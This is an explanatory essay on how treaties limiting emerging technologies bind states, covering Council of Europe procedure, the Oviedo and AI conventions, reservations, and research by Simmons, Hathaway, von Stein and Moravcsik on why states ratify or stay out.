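# Why states ratify or avoid binding treaties limiting emerging technologies

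## How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Most treaties deal with ordinary business such as trade or extradition, but states have also used them to limit what anyone may do with a new technology, from chemical weapons to human cloning. Some of these treaties gain members within a few years, some take decades, and some never take effect. No state has to join, and a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. Consent comes in steps, often years apart, and different people control each step. A government can vote for a treaty and sign it without ever taking on its obligations.

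Most of the rules on these steps come from the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. The British edition, published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office in 1980, records that the United Kingdom ratified the convention in June 1971 and that it entered into force only in January 1980. Some states have never ratified it, but lawyers generally accept that many of its rules restate customary law that binds all states anyway.

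### The Council of Europe and two of its treaties

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, founded in 1949. It is separate from the European Union, although every EU member also belongs to it. EU institutions can adopt rules that, under certain conditions, take effect directly in every member state. The Council of Europe cannot do this and works largely through treaties, which each member may accept or decline. According to *Treaty-Making in the Council of Europe*, a 1999 book by Polakiewicz, a lawyer in its treaty office, these treaties are legally created by the states that sign and ratify them and are not acts of the organisation. The organisation's founding statute also excludes national defence from its work, so a treaty on weapons would have to come from elsewhere.

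The Council of Europe opened the Oviedo Convention, formally the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine (treaty no. 164), for signature in Oviedo, Spain, on 4 April 1997. It aims to protect human dignity and rights in the use of biology and medicine. The convention sets minimum standards, and additional protocols add rules on particular subjects. Each protocol is a treaty that states must ratify separately.

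The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (the AI Convention), number 225 in the Council's treaty series, opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It aims to keep activities across the life of an AI system consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. As a framework convention, it sets out general principles and leaves the detail to national law or later instruments.

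### Drafting, adoption and signature

A treaty usually begins with negotiation among governments. At the United Nations, delegates bargain at a diplomatic conference on behalf of their states. The Council of Europe gives the drafting to a committee of experts, mostly public officials. Governments appoint these experts, but the experts do not directly commit them. The committee can start only with the approval of the Committee of Ministers, the organisation's executive body, on which every member government sits. The experts seldom vote. Polakiewicz explains that frequent majority decisions would lower the chance that many states later ratify, so the need to win votes at home already shapes the draft. A government that dislikes a project can also stay away. The British government took no part in drafting a 1967 convention on foreign money liabilities because business and legal opinion at home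 would not accept the ideas behind it.

Adoption fixes a treaty's text. Under the Vienna Convention, an international conference adopts a treaty by two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Outside a conference, every state that took part in the drafting must agree. In the Council of Europe, the Committee of Ministers adopts the text by two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. Opening the treaty for signature, the next step, now also requires two-thirds of the votes, but until 1993 a single government could block it. A draft on underwater heritage reached the ministers in 1985 but never opened for signature because Greece and Turkey disagreed over how far it should apply in the eastern Aegean. A draft on the pollution of international rivers was also blocked at this stage.

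This process can be very fast when governments want a treaty. After the deaths at the Heysel football stadium in Brussels on 29 May 1985, the Council of Europe adopted a convention on spectator violence in July and opened it for signature in August. It entered into force on 1 November.

An individual state's first public act is to sign the treaty, a decision that lies with its government. In most cases, signing only expresses support and an intention to consider joining. Its one legal effect comes from Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, which obliges a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not become a party. How much this forbids is disputed. Polakiewicz gives the example of Russia, Ukraine and other states, which suspended executions and signed the European protocol against the death penalty before ratifying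 it. Resuming executions would arguably have breached Article 18. For a treaty on a technology, the duty is probably weaker, since a signatory that carries on as before has not obviously defeated the treaty's purpose.

### Approval at home, ratification and entry into force

After signing a treaty, most European governments need parliament's approval before they may ratify it. Polakiewicz wrote in 1999 that in the United Kingdom and Ireland the executive could commit the state without necessarily asking the legislature. A treaty can stall at this stage without anyone voting it down. The government may never put it before parliament, or may want to change domestic law first, which takes time when other bills are more urgent. In 1989, discussing a convention on criminal matters that dated from 1959, a British minister told the House of Lords that the country's practice was to "first put our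 legal house in order" and ratify afterwards.

The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook*, a practical guide for governments, distinguishes ratification at the national level from the international act, in which the state deposits a signed document with the treaty's depositary. The depositary keeps the original treaty and notifies the other states. For Council of Europe treaties, it is the Council's Secretary General. Only the deposit expresses the state's consent, so a parliamentary vote does not bind the state internationally, though newspapers often report it as ratification. The government decides when to make the deposit, generally without a deadline. Voting for a treaty's text in the Council's Committee of Ministers does not create a duty to ratify it. The European Union, which can join some treaties in its own right, signed the AI Convention on the day it opened for signature and ratified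 it on 15 May 2026, some twenty months later, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

States outside the Council of Europe can also join many of its treaties. Those that helped draft a treaty can usually sign it. Others need an invitation from the Committee of Ministers, which in most cases can invite them only once the treaty is in force.

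A treaty binds no state until it reaches its entry-into-force threshold, the number and kind of ratifications its text requires, so a state that has ratified may not yet have any obligations under it. Negotiators choose this threshold, and their choice can matter more than any later decision. The thresholds described in the United Nations handbook vary widely. A 1967 protocol on refugees needed six states, while the statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs every state listed in its annex, so any one of them can block it, and it is still not in force. Once a treaty is in force, the states that have ratified it are its parties, and it continues even if withdrawals reduce their number below the threshold.

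### Reservations and declarations

A state need not accept every article of a treaty. The Vienna Convention defines a reservation as "a unilateral statement, however phrased or named" by which a state, when signing or joining, seeks to exclude or change the legal effect of certain provisions for itself. Article 19 allows a reservation unless the treaty prohibits it, the treaty permits only certain others, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

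In practice, a declaration is a statement in which a state interprets a provision, or makes a choice the treaty allows, without excluding an obligation, though the convention does not define the term. Some treaties require a declaration. A state that joins the AI Convention, for instance, must declare how it will deal with risks from private companies.

Reservations and interpretive declarations are easy to confuse because a statement's label does not decide which it is. When Switzerland ratified the European Convention on Human Rights in 1974, it declared that it interpreted the right to a free interpreter in criminal trials as not permanently exempting the accused from the cost. Four years later, in a case brought by other applicants, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the right did permanently exempt the accused. In 1982 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined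 complaints before the Court did, concluded that the Swiss declaration was a reservation.

Other states mostly decide whether a reservation goes too far, and they rarely object. A state that does not object within twelve months counts as having accepted the reservation. If it does object, the treaty still applies between the two states, except for the provisions the reservation covers, unless the objecting state says otherwise. Polakiewicz argues that this system suits bargains between states but fits badly with treaties that set minimum standards inside each country. In a bargain, a state that excuses itself from a duty also frees the others from that duty towards it, and so gives something up. If a state excuses itself from a rule on medical research, the other parties gain nothing from being freed from the same rule towards that state, because their duties concern patients on their own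 territory. The Council of Europe therefore tends to negotiate reservations in advance and list the permitted ones in the treaty.

### From treaty to national law

A ratified treaty binds the state towards other states, but whether a patient or a company can rely on it in a national court depends on the country's constitution. In Belgium, France, Luxembourg and Portugal, a treaty becomes part of domestic law once the state has ratified and published it. In Germany and Italy, the law by which parliament approves a treaty also makes the treaty's rules part of domestic law. In the United Kingdom and Ireland, a treaty does not become part of domestic law until parliament passes a separate statute.

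Whether a state's courts can apply a ratified treaty directly usually depends on whether parliament had to consent to it first. If ministers can ratify alone, direct application would let them change the law without parliament. Prior parliamentary consent removes that problem. The Nordic states are an exception, because their parliaments approve treaties but this approval does not turn them into national law. Norway, for example, ratified the European Convention on Human Rights in 1952 but did not incorporate it into national law until 1999.

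Whether courts can apply a treaty directly also depends on its wording. Belgium's Court of Cassation held in 1983 that a national can invoke a treaty only if the obligation is complete and precise and the parties meant to give individuals rights or duties. According to Polakiewicz, most Council of Europe treaties fail that test because they state general principles and give a judge no specific standard to apply. Courts can disagree about a single treaty. The Dutch Supreme Court applied the right to strike in the European Social Charter directly in 1986, while France's highest administrative court refused to apply other articles of the charter.

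A treaty may stall after ratification if parliament passes no implementing law and the courts will not act without one. Under international law, the state still cannot use its internal law to justify a failure to perform. But a treaty can let each party choose how to carry it out. During the drafting of the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, wanted every party to write the convention's substance into its own legislation. The Committee of Ministers declined, and the final text requires only "the necessary measures". Polakiewicz notes that the stricter wording might have deterred some states that were otherwise willing to ratify.

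### Enforcement and withdrawal

No international body has general power to enforce treaties. If one party commits a material breach, the others may in some circumstances suspend or end the treaty, but this is of little use when the aim was to keep everyone under the same limit. The European Convention on Human Rights is exceptional in having a court that hears complaints from individuals and gives binding judgments. Other Council of Europe treaties rely at most on committees, which typically read reports from governments and make recommendations. How much such a treaty restrains a government depends largely on national courts, parliaments and public opinion.

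Finally, a state can withdraw. Nearly all Council of Europe treaties allow a party to do so by written notice, usually of three, six or twelve months, without the other parties' consent. Few states have done so. The best-known case is Greece, whose military dictatorship gave notice of withdrawal from the European Convention on Human Rights in December 1969, while Denmark, Norway and Sweden were pursuing a complaint against it. The European Commission of Human Rights held that it could still hear a complaint about earlier conduct, but it could not finish its work because the Greek authorities refused to co-operate. Greece ratified the Convention again in 1974, after the return of democracy.

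### Depth and participation

The number of ratifications is an incomplete measure of a treaty's success, although it is public and easy to compare.

Treaties vary in depth, which is how far they require states to depart from what they would have done without them. Depth is hard to observe because nobody can see what a state would have done otherwise. It also differs between parties to the same treaty. The AI Convention requires each party to "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so a state with adequate laws can simply keep them, while a state with none must pass new ones. Reservations further reduce depth for the states that make them.

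The other is participation, meaning how many states become parties and whether they are the ones whose conduct matters. A ban on weapons in orbit would restrain nobody if its only parties were thirty states without space programmes. Some negotiators have allowed for this. The International Tropical Timber Agreement of 2006, another example in the United Nations handbook, made its full entry into force depend on how many governments joined and on whether the importing countries among them accounted for at least 60 per cent of the world's tropical timber imports.

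A treaty that demands little is easier to join, so a deeper treaty may attract fewer parties. The number of parties therefore does not show whether any of them gave up something they wanted. To judge that, one has to know why states joined or stayed out, and there are four rival explanations. The first is that states ratify treaties that require what they already do, so a treaty mostly records existing national law. The second is that governments ratify to bind themselves, and especially their successors, to a policy that might otherwise not last. The third is that moral disagreement keeps states out, because a single text cannot satisfy countries that differ over what is wrong. The fourth is that states refuse limits on technologies that give them a military or economic advantage, whatever they think of the principle.

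## The view that states ratify what they already do

Governments comply with most of the treaties they join. The international lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that nations observe "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time", and Hathaway (2002) says most of the profession assumes this. In the early 1990s several scholars, including Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and Oran Young, found that record encouraging. They argued that governments seldom break a treaty on purpose, and usually fall short because of vague wording, a lack of money or staff, or social and economic changes outside their control. They therefore favored discussion and practical help over punishment, which they thought did little good.

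The first explanation of ratification is that governments join only treaties that match what they would do anyway. If so, compliance will be high even where treaties change nothing.

### Easy treaties and high compliance

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) developed this doubt into a full argument in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, using a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching do any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a district without cuts. The players make few mistakes in either place, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks the possibility that her orchestras switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating limits they expect to break. A low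 rate of violations therefore means little without knowing how difficult the treaty was to keep.

They measure a treaty's difficulty by its depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They suggest estimating that baseline from policy at the time of signature or from the trend in the years before, and they admit that both methods are crude.

A model of tariffs explains why governments might avoid deep treaties. Two states both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more if it keeps its own tariff while the other cuts. The only deterrent is that the injured state can retaliate by raising its tariffs again for some time. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, so deterring cheating requires longer retaliation. In the worked example, tariffs start at 100 per cent. Two periods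 of retaliation can protect a treaty that cuts them by 5 per cent, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Governments that cannot or will not retaliate for long enough to protect a deep treaty will settle for shallow ones, which will have excellent compliance records.

The history of arms control partly supports Downs and colleagues. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at the number already built or under construction and allowed both sides to add missiles on submarines. SALT II allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Downs and colleagues also cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and argue that most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification.

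That timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments and companies may cut early in anticipation of a treaty. The treaties from the end of the Cold War are also hard to reconcile with the argument. The strategic arms reduction talks produced cuts of about 30 per cent in the missiles and bombers they covered and 40 per cent in warheads, with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so earlier Soviet policy is a poor guide to what would have happened without a treaty. This is reasonable, but it also shows how easily defenders of the argument can account for a counterexample.

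Selection can happen at two stages. Negotiators may write a treaty that demands little of any state, which is the main concern of Downs and colleagues. The states that find the finished text undemanding may then be the ones that join. Only the second stage can explain why some states ratify a treaty and others do not, since all of them face the same text.

### A test on payment restrictions

The best-known test of whether states tend to join treaties they already follow comes from monetary law. Under Article VIII of the treaty that founded the International Monetary Fund (IMF), members promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions such as imports, but they may delay accepting this obligation. Researchers call acceptance "signing", but it is closer to ratification because it binds the state and the state cannot formally withdraw it. The political scientist Beth Simmons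 found in 2000 that states bound by Article VIII were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than similar states that were not. She argued that a legal promise makes reversing a policy more damaging to a government's reputation.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data, which cover up to 133 IMF members each year from 1967 to 1997. The raw gap is very large. States bound by Article VIII had restrictions in 26 per cent of the yearly observations, and other states in 76 per cent. Much of the change came before the commitment, however. Among states that eventually accepted the article, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent, and the fall began about four years before acceptance. During those years their conduct was statistically indistinguishable from that of states already bound, once von Stein had allowed for economic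 conditions. IMF practice helps to explain this. The Fund usually encourages a member to remove its restrictions first and presses for the legal commitment afterwards.

Comparing members with non-members is therefore like testing a drug by letting people decide for themselves whether to take it. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as growth or currency reserves, but a finance ministry's real attachment to open markets appears in no dataset. To allow for such causes, von Stein estimated one equation for acceptance together with separate equations for restrictions among states that had accepted and states that had not. In outline:

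- tendency to accept = measured conditions + *μ*
- tendency to restrict = measured conditions + *ε*

Here *μ* and *ε* stand for everything unmeasured. If they are unrelated, an ordinary comparison is fair. If the hidden causes that lead a state to accept also lead it away from restrictions, *μ* and *ε* are negatively correlated, and an ordinary comparison overstates the treaty's effect by including the effect of those causes. On a scale from −1 to +1, von Stein estimated the correlation at −0.53 for states that had accepted and −0.34 for the others, though the second estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

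After this correction, the commitment lowered the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in a state's first year without them. In the second year the effect was close to zero, compared with 23 points in the ordinary model. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mainly screens out states that are unlikely to comply, because meeting the conditions for entry takes so much effort.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied in the same issue of the journal. They argue that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. The governments that join are those that intend to comply, but a later crisis may tempt them to change course, and a government that has staked its reputation on the treaty will then try harder to resist. Early compliance does not show that the treaty had no effect, since a government may change its policy in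 order to join.

Simmons and Hopkins also dispute the statistics. One variable in von Stein's model marked the years after acceptance and so predicted acceptance almost perfectly, which makes the estimates from this type of model unreliable. They then changed the modelling choices one at a time. When they removed only the correction for hidden causes, the estimated effect was about 14 points in the first year and 16 in the second, compared with 10 and 13 in their rerun with the correction. Most of the drop from the original 27 points therefore came from other choices, especially how the model handled time since the last restriction.

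They used matching for their own estimate. They could pair between 42 and 47 of the 66 countries that had newly accepted the article with countries that had not accepted it but had restricted payments equally often over the previous four years and were similar economically and politically. The countries that accepted were 18 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in the same year and 24 points less likely in the next. Both estimates have wide margins of error, and the second could be anywhere from 4 to 43 points.

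Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge that matching cannot adjust for causes nobody has measured. In their first matched sample, about two-thirds of the accepting countries still had restrictions the year before they accepted, so the estimate rests largely on states that changed late and applies less to those that had opened up years earlier. The IMF also generally did not admit members that still had restrictions, so part of the drop may reflect this condition of entry.

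The exchange doesn't settle how large the treaty's effect is, but it shows that states select themselves into treaties. Anyone who credits a treaty with its members' good conduct has to allow for that selection. Limits on a technology may constrain states less than Article VIII did, because importers and banks quickly notice blocked payments, but few outsiders would notice that a ministry had failed to inspect an embryo laboratory.

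### Why states far from the standard may still join

Many governments that torture have joined treaties against torture, which is hard to explain if states ratify only what they already do. Hathaway's *The Cost of Commitment* (2003) compared ratification in 166 countries over forty years. Countries had ratified the United Nations Convention Against Torture in 47 per cent of the years when their torture records were relatively bad, compared with 41 per cent of the years when their records were better. Afghanistan and Colombia ratified in 1987, while Belgium and Iceland did not ratify until the second half of the 1990s.

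Hathaway argues that governments consider both how much a treaty would require them to change and how likely they are to have to make those changes. No outside body imposes sanctions for breaking the torture convention, so that likelihood depends on conditions at home. A treaty gives people grounds to sue or embarrass the government where courts are independent and the press and campaign groups are free. If these institutions are weak, a government can ratify, gain some goodwill abroad and carry on as before.

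Hathaway's figures partly fit this account. Non-democracies with worse torture records had ratified the convention 40 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those with better records. Among democracies, there was no significant difference, contrary to the argument. Hathaway suggests that many of the democracies with poor records were new regimes with their own reasons to join. The expected pattern appears for Article 22, an optional clause that lets individuals complain to a United Nations committee. Democracies with better records had accepted it 40 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for those with worse records.

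Those comparisons do not adjust for other differences between countries. *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?* (Hathaway 2007) adjusts for several. Its data cover more than 160 countries and include treaties on torture, civil and political rights, and discrimination against women. In the most democratic states, each step up a 0-to-2 torture scale was associated with about a 30 per cent lower chance of ratifying the torture convention. In the least democratic states, a worse record made no statistically detectable difference. Most of the tests showed a similar pattern, though some of the results were weak.

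Democracy is only a rough proxy for enforcement in these studies, because democracies differ widely in how their courts treat international law, as the Dutch and French rulings on the European Social Charter showed. Most members of the Council of Europe hold competitive elections, so comparing their courts is more informative than comparing whether they are democracies.

### A simple model of the decision

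The argument about depth and the argument about enforcement combine into one rule. A state ratifies when

*B* > *p* × *d* × *c*

where *B* is the benefit of membership, *p* the chance that someone will enforce the treaty against the state, *d* the distance between its law and the treaty, and *c* the cost of closing one unit of that distance. The right-hand side is the expected cost of joining. The numbers below are invented, and every state has the same benefit and the same cost per unit so that only distance and enforcement vary.

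| Invented state | *B* | *p* | *d* | *c* | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aland: law already complies | 10 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | Ratifies |
| Borland: distant law, strong courts | 10 | 0.8 | 6 | 5 | 24 | Stays out |
| Corland: distant law, weak courts | 10 | 0.1 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Ratifies |

The treaty gains two parties and achieves very little. Aland has nothing to change, and Corland will on average close 0.6 of its 6 units (0.1 × 6). Borland stays out because it would have closed 4.8.

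If the negotiators add an international complaints body that raises Corland's chance of enforcement from 0.1 to 0.5, Corland's expected cost rises to 15 and it no longer joins. Borland is no closer to joining, so the treaty has stronger enforcement but only one party. If Borland may use a reservation to exclude the articles that account for 4 of its 6 units, its expected cost falls to 8 and it ratifies, though it has then promised much less. Borland would also join if its parliament had already changed the law for domestic reasons, and an observer who counted only ratifications might credit the treaty with the reform.

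The rule leaves a good deal out. *Distance* here refers to law, whereas Hathaway measured conduct, and a state can have a perfect statute that nobody applies. The benefit of ratifying also depends on the treaty. A government gains nothing directly when another state stops mistreating its own citizens, but it may gain a great deal when a rival gives up a weapon. Finally, distance can change. A country with no cloning laboratories can comply with a cloning ban today without changing anything, but if its government hopes to build a biotechnology industry, the distance that matters is the one it expects in ten or twenty years.

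### What the view predicts

Applied to a real treaty, the model gives different predictions for the three kinds of state.

| | Law already complies | Distant law, strong courts | Distant law, weak courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ratifies early | Waits until the law has changed, or stays out | May ratify early |
| Reservations | Few or none | Narrow ones, on the articles that conflict with national law | Few, since little depends on the text |
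| Legal change | None needed | Before ratification | Little at any time |

The order of events is the easiest of these to check and to misread. If a parliament rewrites its law on genetic testing and ratifies a year later, the government may have passed the reform in order to ratify, or it may have passed it for other reasons and then found ratification easy. The bill's stated purpose helps to decide between the two, as does a comparison with similar countries that never joined. If those countries passed much the same law at about the same time, the treaty probably had little effect.

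Clear evidence against the view would include many states with strong courts that ratified a treaty without reservations while their law still conflicted with it, and whose judges or parliaments then changed the law because of the treaty. A few such cases would not be enough, since governments sometimes misjudge what they are signing.

### Compliant states that never join

In the model, joining has no downside for Aland, so even a tiny benefit should persuade it. In practice, many states stay out of treaties whose requirements their own law already meets. Von Stein noticed something similar at the IMF, which was better at keeping out states that would not comply than at persuading compliant ones to accept the obligation.

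Part of the answer may be that joining always takes some effort. Officials have to check the text against existing law, and a minister has to find time for it in parliament. If that fixed effort counts as 2 and the benefit to Aland is only 1, Aland will not join. The benefit may well be that small because, as Hathaway points out, a state with a good reputation gains little from one more treaty and has more to lose if someone exposes a lapse.

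Such a state may also hold back because treaties often use broad language, and it cannot be sure that judges will read that language as its own lawyers do. Hathaway adds that ratification can move decisions from ministers to legislators and judges, which a government may dislike even when it agrees with every article of the treaty. In the terms of the model, a distance that looks like zero may turn out to be one or two units, and that risk is more serious where courts are strong.

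These explanations are plausible, but they make the view harder to test, because researchers can explain any state that stays out by adding hidden burdens after the fact. Those burdens need independent evidence, such as a ministry's legal advice or a bill repeatedly dropped from the parliamentary timetable. Without it, researchers cannot distinguish a government that found ratification too much trouble from one that objected to the treaty on principle.

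The view also has difficulty explaining why some states join when it predicts they would stay out. Hathaway (2007) found that regimes no more than ten years old were two to four times as likely as older ones to ratify each of the main treaties, whatever their record. Some of these governments may have wanted approval abroad. Others may have wanted the courts to hold their successors to the treaty, so a high chance of enforcement would have been a reason for them to join.

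## The view that governments ratify in order to bind themselves

A government that expects to lose power one day may want to limit what its successors can do. Governments do this at home when they create constitutional courts or independent central banks, which restrict both them and their successors. The second explanation of ratification is that governments join treaties for the same reason.

### Who wanted a human rights court in 1950

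The best-known version of the argument is in *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (Moravcsik 2000), a study of the negotiations that produced the European Convention on Human Rights. Moravcsik expected new democracies to lead. A government that accepts an international court risks having foreign judges overrule its laws, but it also gains some protection if an undemocratic party later takes office. That protection is very useful where democracy is fragile, of little use where it is secure, and of no use to dictatorships. Most scholars at the time thought that powerful democracies had pressed such treaties on weaker states, or that long-established democracies had persuaded others to accept them. Both explanations imply that the old democracies should have led.

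Moravcsik tested this on two questions that divided the negotiators in 1949 and 1950: whether every member must accept the court's jurisdiction, and whether every member must let individuals bring complaints. All six democracies established between 1920 and 1950 (Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy and West Germany) wanted both to be compulsory. Of the seven older democracies, only Belgium did, and only after changing its mind late in the talks. Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden opposed one or both, and Luxembourg opposed or abstained. So did Greece and Turkey, which Moravcsik classed as unstable or undemocratic.

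Fifteen countries make a small sample, but the records of the debates support the same conclusion. Pierre-Henri Teitgen, the French politician who led the campaign for the convention, presented it as a defence against fascism and communism when the Communists were the largest party in France. British officials told their cabinet that the convention matched existing law in all but "a small number of comparatively trivial cases". They still fought the compulsory court, partly because they feared lawsuits from "Communists, crooks, and cranks of every type". Britain saw no domestic benefit that would justify even a small burden.

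Britain persuaded the others to make both provisions optional and then ratified without difficulty. France, which had argued for a compulsory court, did not ratify until 1974. Moravcsik's evidence therefore explains which governments wanted strong enforcement better than it explains which ones joined.

Hafner-Burton, Mansfield and Pevehouse extend the argument to other human rights institutions. They reason that joining a demanding institution makes a new government's promise of reform more credible at home and abroad, and that mature democracies and dictatorships have less to gain. *Why Governments Cede Sovereignty*, a study of regional human rights bodies, notes that the theory makes separate predictions about newly democratic governments and those with weak democratic institutions, and it questions how earlier research tested these predictions.

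### Sincere and strategic ratifiers

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2009) studied ratification worldwide and sorted governments into three groups. Sincere ratifiers value a treaty's content and expect to comply. Strategic ratifiers do not intend to comply, but hope to win short-term approval or avoid criticism. False negatives share a treaty's values but still fail to join. Her standard example of a false negative is the United States, which has reasonably good legal protection for women and children but has not ratified the United Nations conventions on either.

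Simmons studied six United Nations treaties: the covenants on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights, and the conventions on racial discrimination, discrimination against women, torture, and children's rights. For each treaty, she estimated how much each characteristic of a country that had not yet ratified raised or lowered its chance of ratifying in a given year. The main samples ranged from 73 to 138 countries.

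Democracy made ratification more likely. Each extra point on a 21-point democracy scale raised the yearly chance of ratifying the civil and political covenant by about 11 per cent, so a ten-point difference almost tripled it. For the children's convention, the effect was about 4 per cent a point. Compared with countries that had never been democratic, those that had been democratic since the Second World War were about three times as likely to ratify the two covenants in any year, and new democracies were about 2.6 times as likely. For the later conventions on women and children, new democracies were 50 to 60 per cent more likely to ratify, while long-standing democracies showed no clear difference.

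The later conventions fit Moravcsik's argument better than the covenants do. Simmons draws a simpler conclusion, that most governments ratify treaties they believe in and can follow without undue difficulty. This overlaps heavily with the first explanation, since a government that agrees with a treaty usually has little to change. The two views differ mainly on what happens after ratification, because Simmons argues that the commitment restrains governments once their circumstances or leaders change.

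Strategic ratification is risky, and it appeals most to rulers who expect to leave power before anyone holds the state to the treaty. Undemocratic governments that had been in power longer were more likely to ratify four of the six treaties. Some rulers misjudge the risk. Augusto Pinochet's government in Chile ratified the torture convention in 1988, and ten years later it provided the legal grounds for holding him in London.

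Hollyer and Rosendorff argue that some repressive rulers do want to bind themselves. Ratifying the torture convention makes the consequences of torturing more severe for these rulers, and by torturing anyway they show opponents what they will risk to stay in power. Simmons (2012) replies in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* that such rulers would advertise their torture, whereas nearly all governments deny it.

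Other findings fit neither view well. *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* (2009) points out that self-binding does little to explain why so many states accept human rights obligations and violate them. Schoner (2020) finds no clear pattern in whether the most repressive states let individuals complain to international bodies. These states should be the least willing to do so if the burden of enforcement determined their choice.

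### How a treaty can restrain later governments

A treaty can bind a future government only if someone holds that government to it. Other states rarely do this, because pressing a trading partner or ally over human rights can damage the relationship. Simmons therefore looks for enforcement inside the country and describes three ways it can happen.

A treaty can change the legislative agenda. For example, a government's silence on child soldiers means little until a treaty on the subject is open for ratification. Silence then starts to look like opposition, so even a sympathetic government may act sooner than it had planned. The effect should be strongest in presidential systems, where the legislature largely controls its own agenda but the president negotiates treaties and can submit them to it.

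Treaties can also constrain governments through litigation, in countries whose courts can apply them. Israel's Supreme Court ruled that certain interrogation methods broke the country's obligations under the torture convention. Parliament could still override the ruling by statute, but only by openly legalising those methods. Litigation requires independent courts and people who know their rights and can afford to sue. The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg has called it a "hollow hope" and argues that court victories added little to the American civil rights movement. Simmons answers that even a lost case can publicise a cause and attract supporters.

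The last mechanism is mobilisation. People organise when they have much to gain and a reasonable chance of success, and a ratified treaty can increase both. It may lead them to see a grievance as a violation of their rights, and it gives them a promise by their own government to cite. People in stable democracies already have most of these rights, so they have less to gain, while protest in stable dictatorships is unlikely to succeed. Treaties should therefore matter most in countries between the two, and Simmons finds that rights practices improve most in these countries after ratification.

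In surveys between 2005 and 2011, Simmons also asked people in the United States and Colombia whether their country should limit psychological abuse of detainees even if this made it harder to gather intelligence. Half of them, chosen at random, also read that their country had ratified a treaty outlawing such abuse. This raised the share answering yes from 56 to 67 per cent in the United States and from 37 to 50 per cent in Colombia. The respondents were students, academics and conference participants, so the general public may react less. The experiment measured opinions, which a government may ignore.

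Simmons also found, with Tom Ginsburg and Zachary Elkins, that countries which had ratified the civil and political covenant later wrote constitutions much closer to it than their earlier ones, while the constitutions of countries that had not ratified moved less toward it. If ratification caused this difference, it helped put the treaty's rules in a form that is usually harder to repeal than a statute. But a government that has just replaced a dictatorship may ratify treaties and rewrite the constitution as part of the same reform.

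A successor government can also withdraw from a treaty, as the Greek dictatorship did from the European Convention. This is consistent with Moravcsik's argument. He finds that the convention's supporters expected it mainly to alert people at home when a government was breaking the democratic order, and a formal withdrawal gives them a clear warning.

### Neighbours and rewards

Some governments may ratify because others have. Simmons found that countries were more likely to ratify the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the Convention against Torture and the Convention on the Rights of the Child when more countries in their region had already done so. Their neighbours may have persuaded them, or they may have wanted to avoid standing out, since campaigners can put far more pressure on one of five remaining holdouts than on one of fifty.

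Simmons tried to separate persuasion by neighbours from copying them for cover by asking where and when the regional effect was strongest. Persuasion should work best where neighbours already treat rights similarly, meet often to negotiate human rights agreements, and have a free press. Its effect should also grow over time. For most of the treaties, she found roughly the reverse. The effect was stronger before 1990 and in regions with few human rights agreements, and for several treaties it was stronger where governments controlled the press. These tests are indirect, but they suggest that the imitators mostly wanted cover. Copying should therefore explain less about ratification in Western Europe, which has a free press and many human rights agreements.

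Many scholars have also assumed that states ratify for material rewards. Goodliffe and Hawkins, for example, argued in a 2006 study of the torture convention that other states and companies reward ratification with investment, trade, aid and better political relations. In *Rewards for Ratification* (2015), Nielsen and Simmons tested whether states receive such rewards. They examined the civil and political covenant, the torture convention, and the optional complaints procedure attached to each. They matched countries that ratified with similar countries that had not, controlled for human rights practices, and compared outcomes over the next six years.

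Aid hardly changed after ratification. Estimates for the four agreements ranged from a loss of 66 cents to a gain of $1.25 per person over the six years, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. Only 16 of the 448 alternative versions of the analysis supported any aid reward. Ratifying the covenant or the torture complaints procedure raised the chance of a trade agreement with a given partner by about 2.5 percentage points, but trade did not measurably increase, and investment treaties became no more likely. Officials in Norway and Germany said their governments did not tie aid to ratification.

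Governments received little praise for ratifying human rights treaties. Simmons reports that the US State Department completely ignored ratifications in 3,625 daily briefings, and that 34,335 European Union press releases contained only very weak signs of recognition, and only for the torture convention. Governments might still ratify in the mistaken hope of a reward, but Nielsen and Simmons argue that they would eventually notice that none came. These findings cover only human rights treaties, whereas other treaties could themselves reward their parties with access to a technology or a market.

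### Why states that agree with a treaty delay

The first explanation does not easily account for states that already comply with a treaty but never join it, unless researchers can find independent evidence of hidden burdens. Simmons provides some of that evidence by comparing national institutions, most of which existed long before the treaties.

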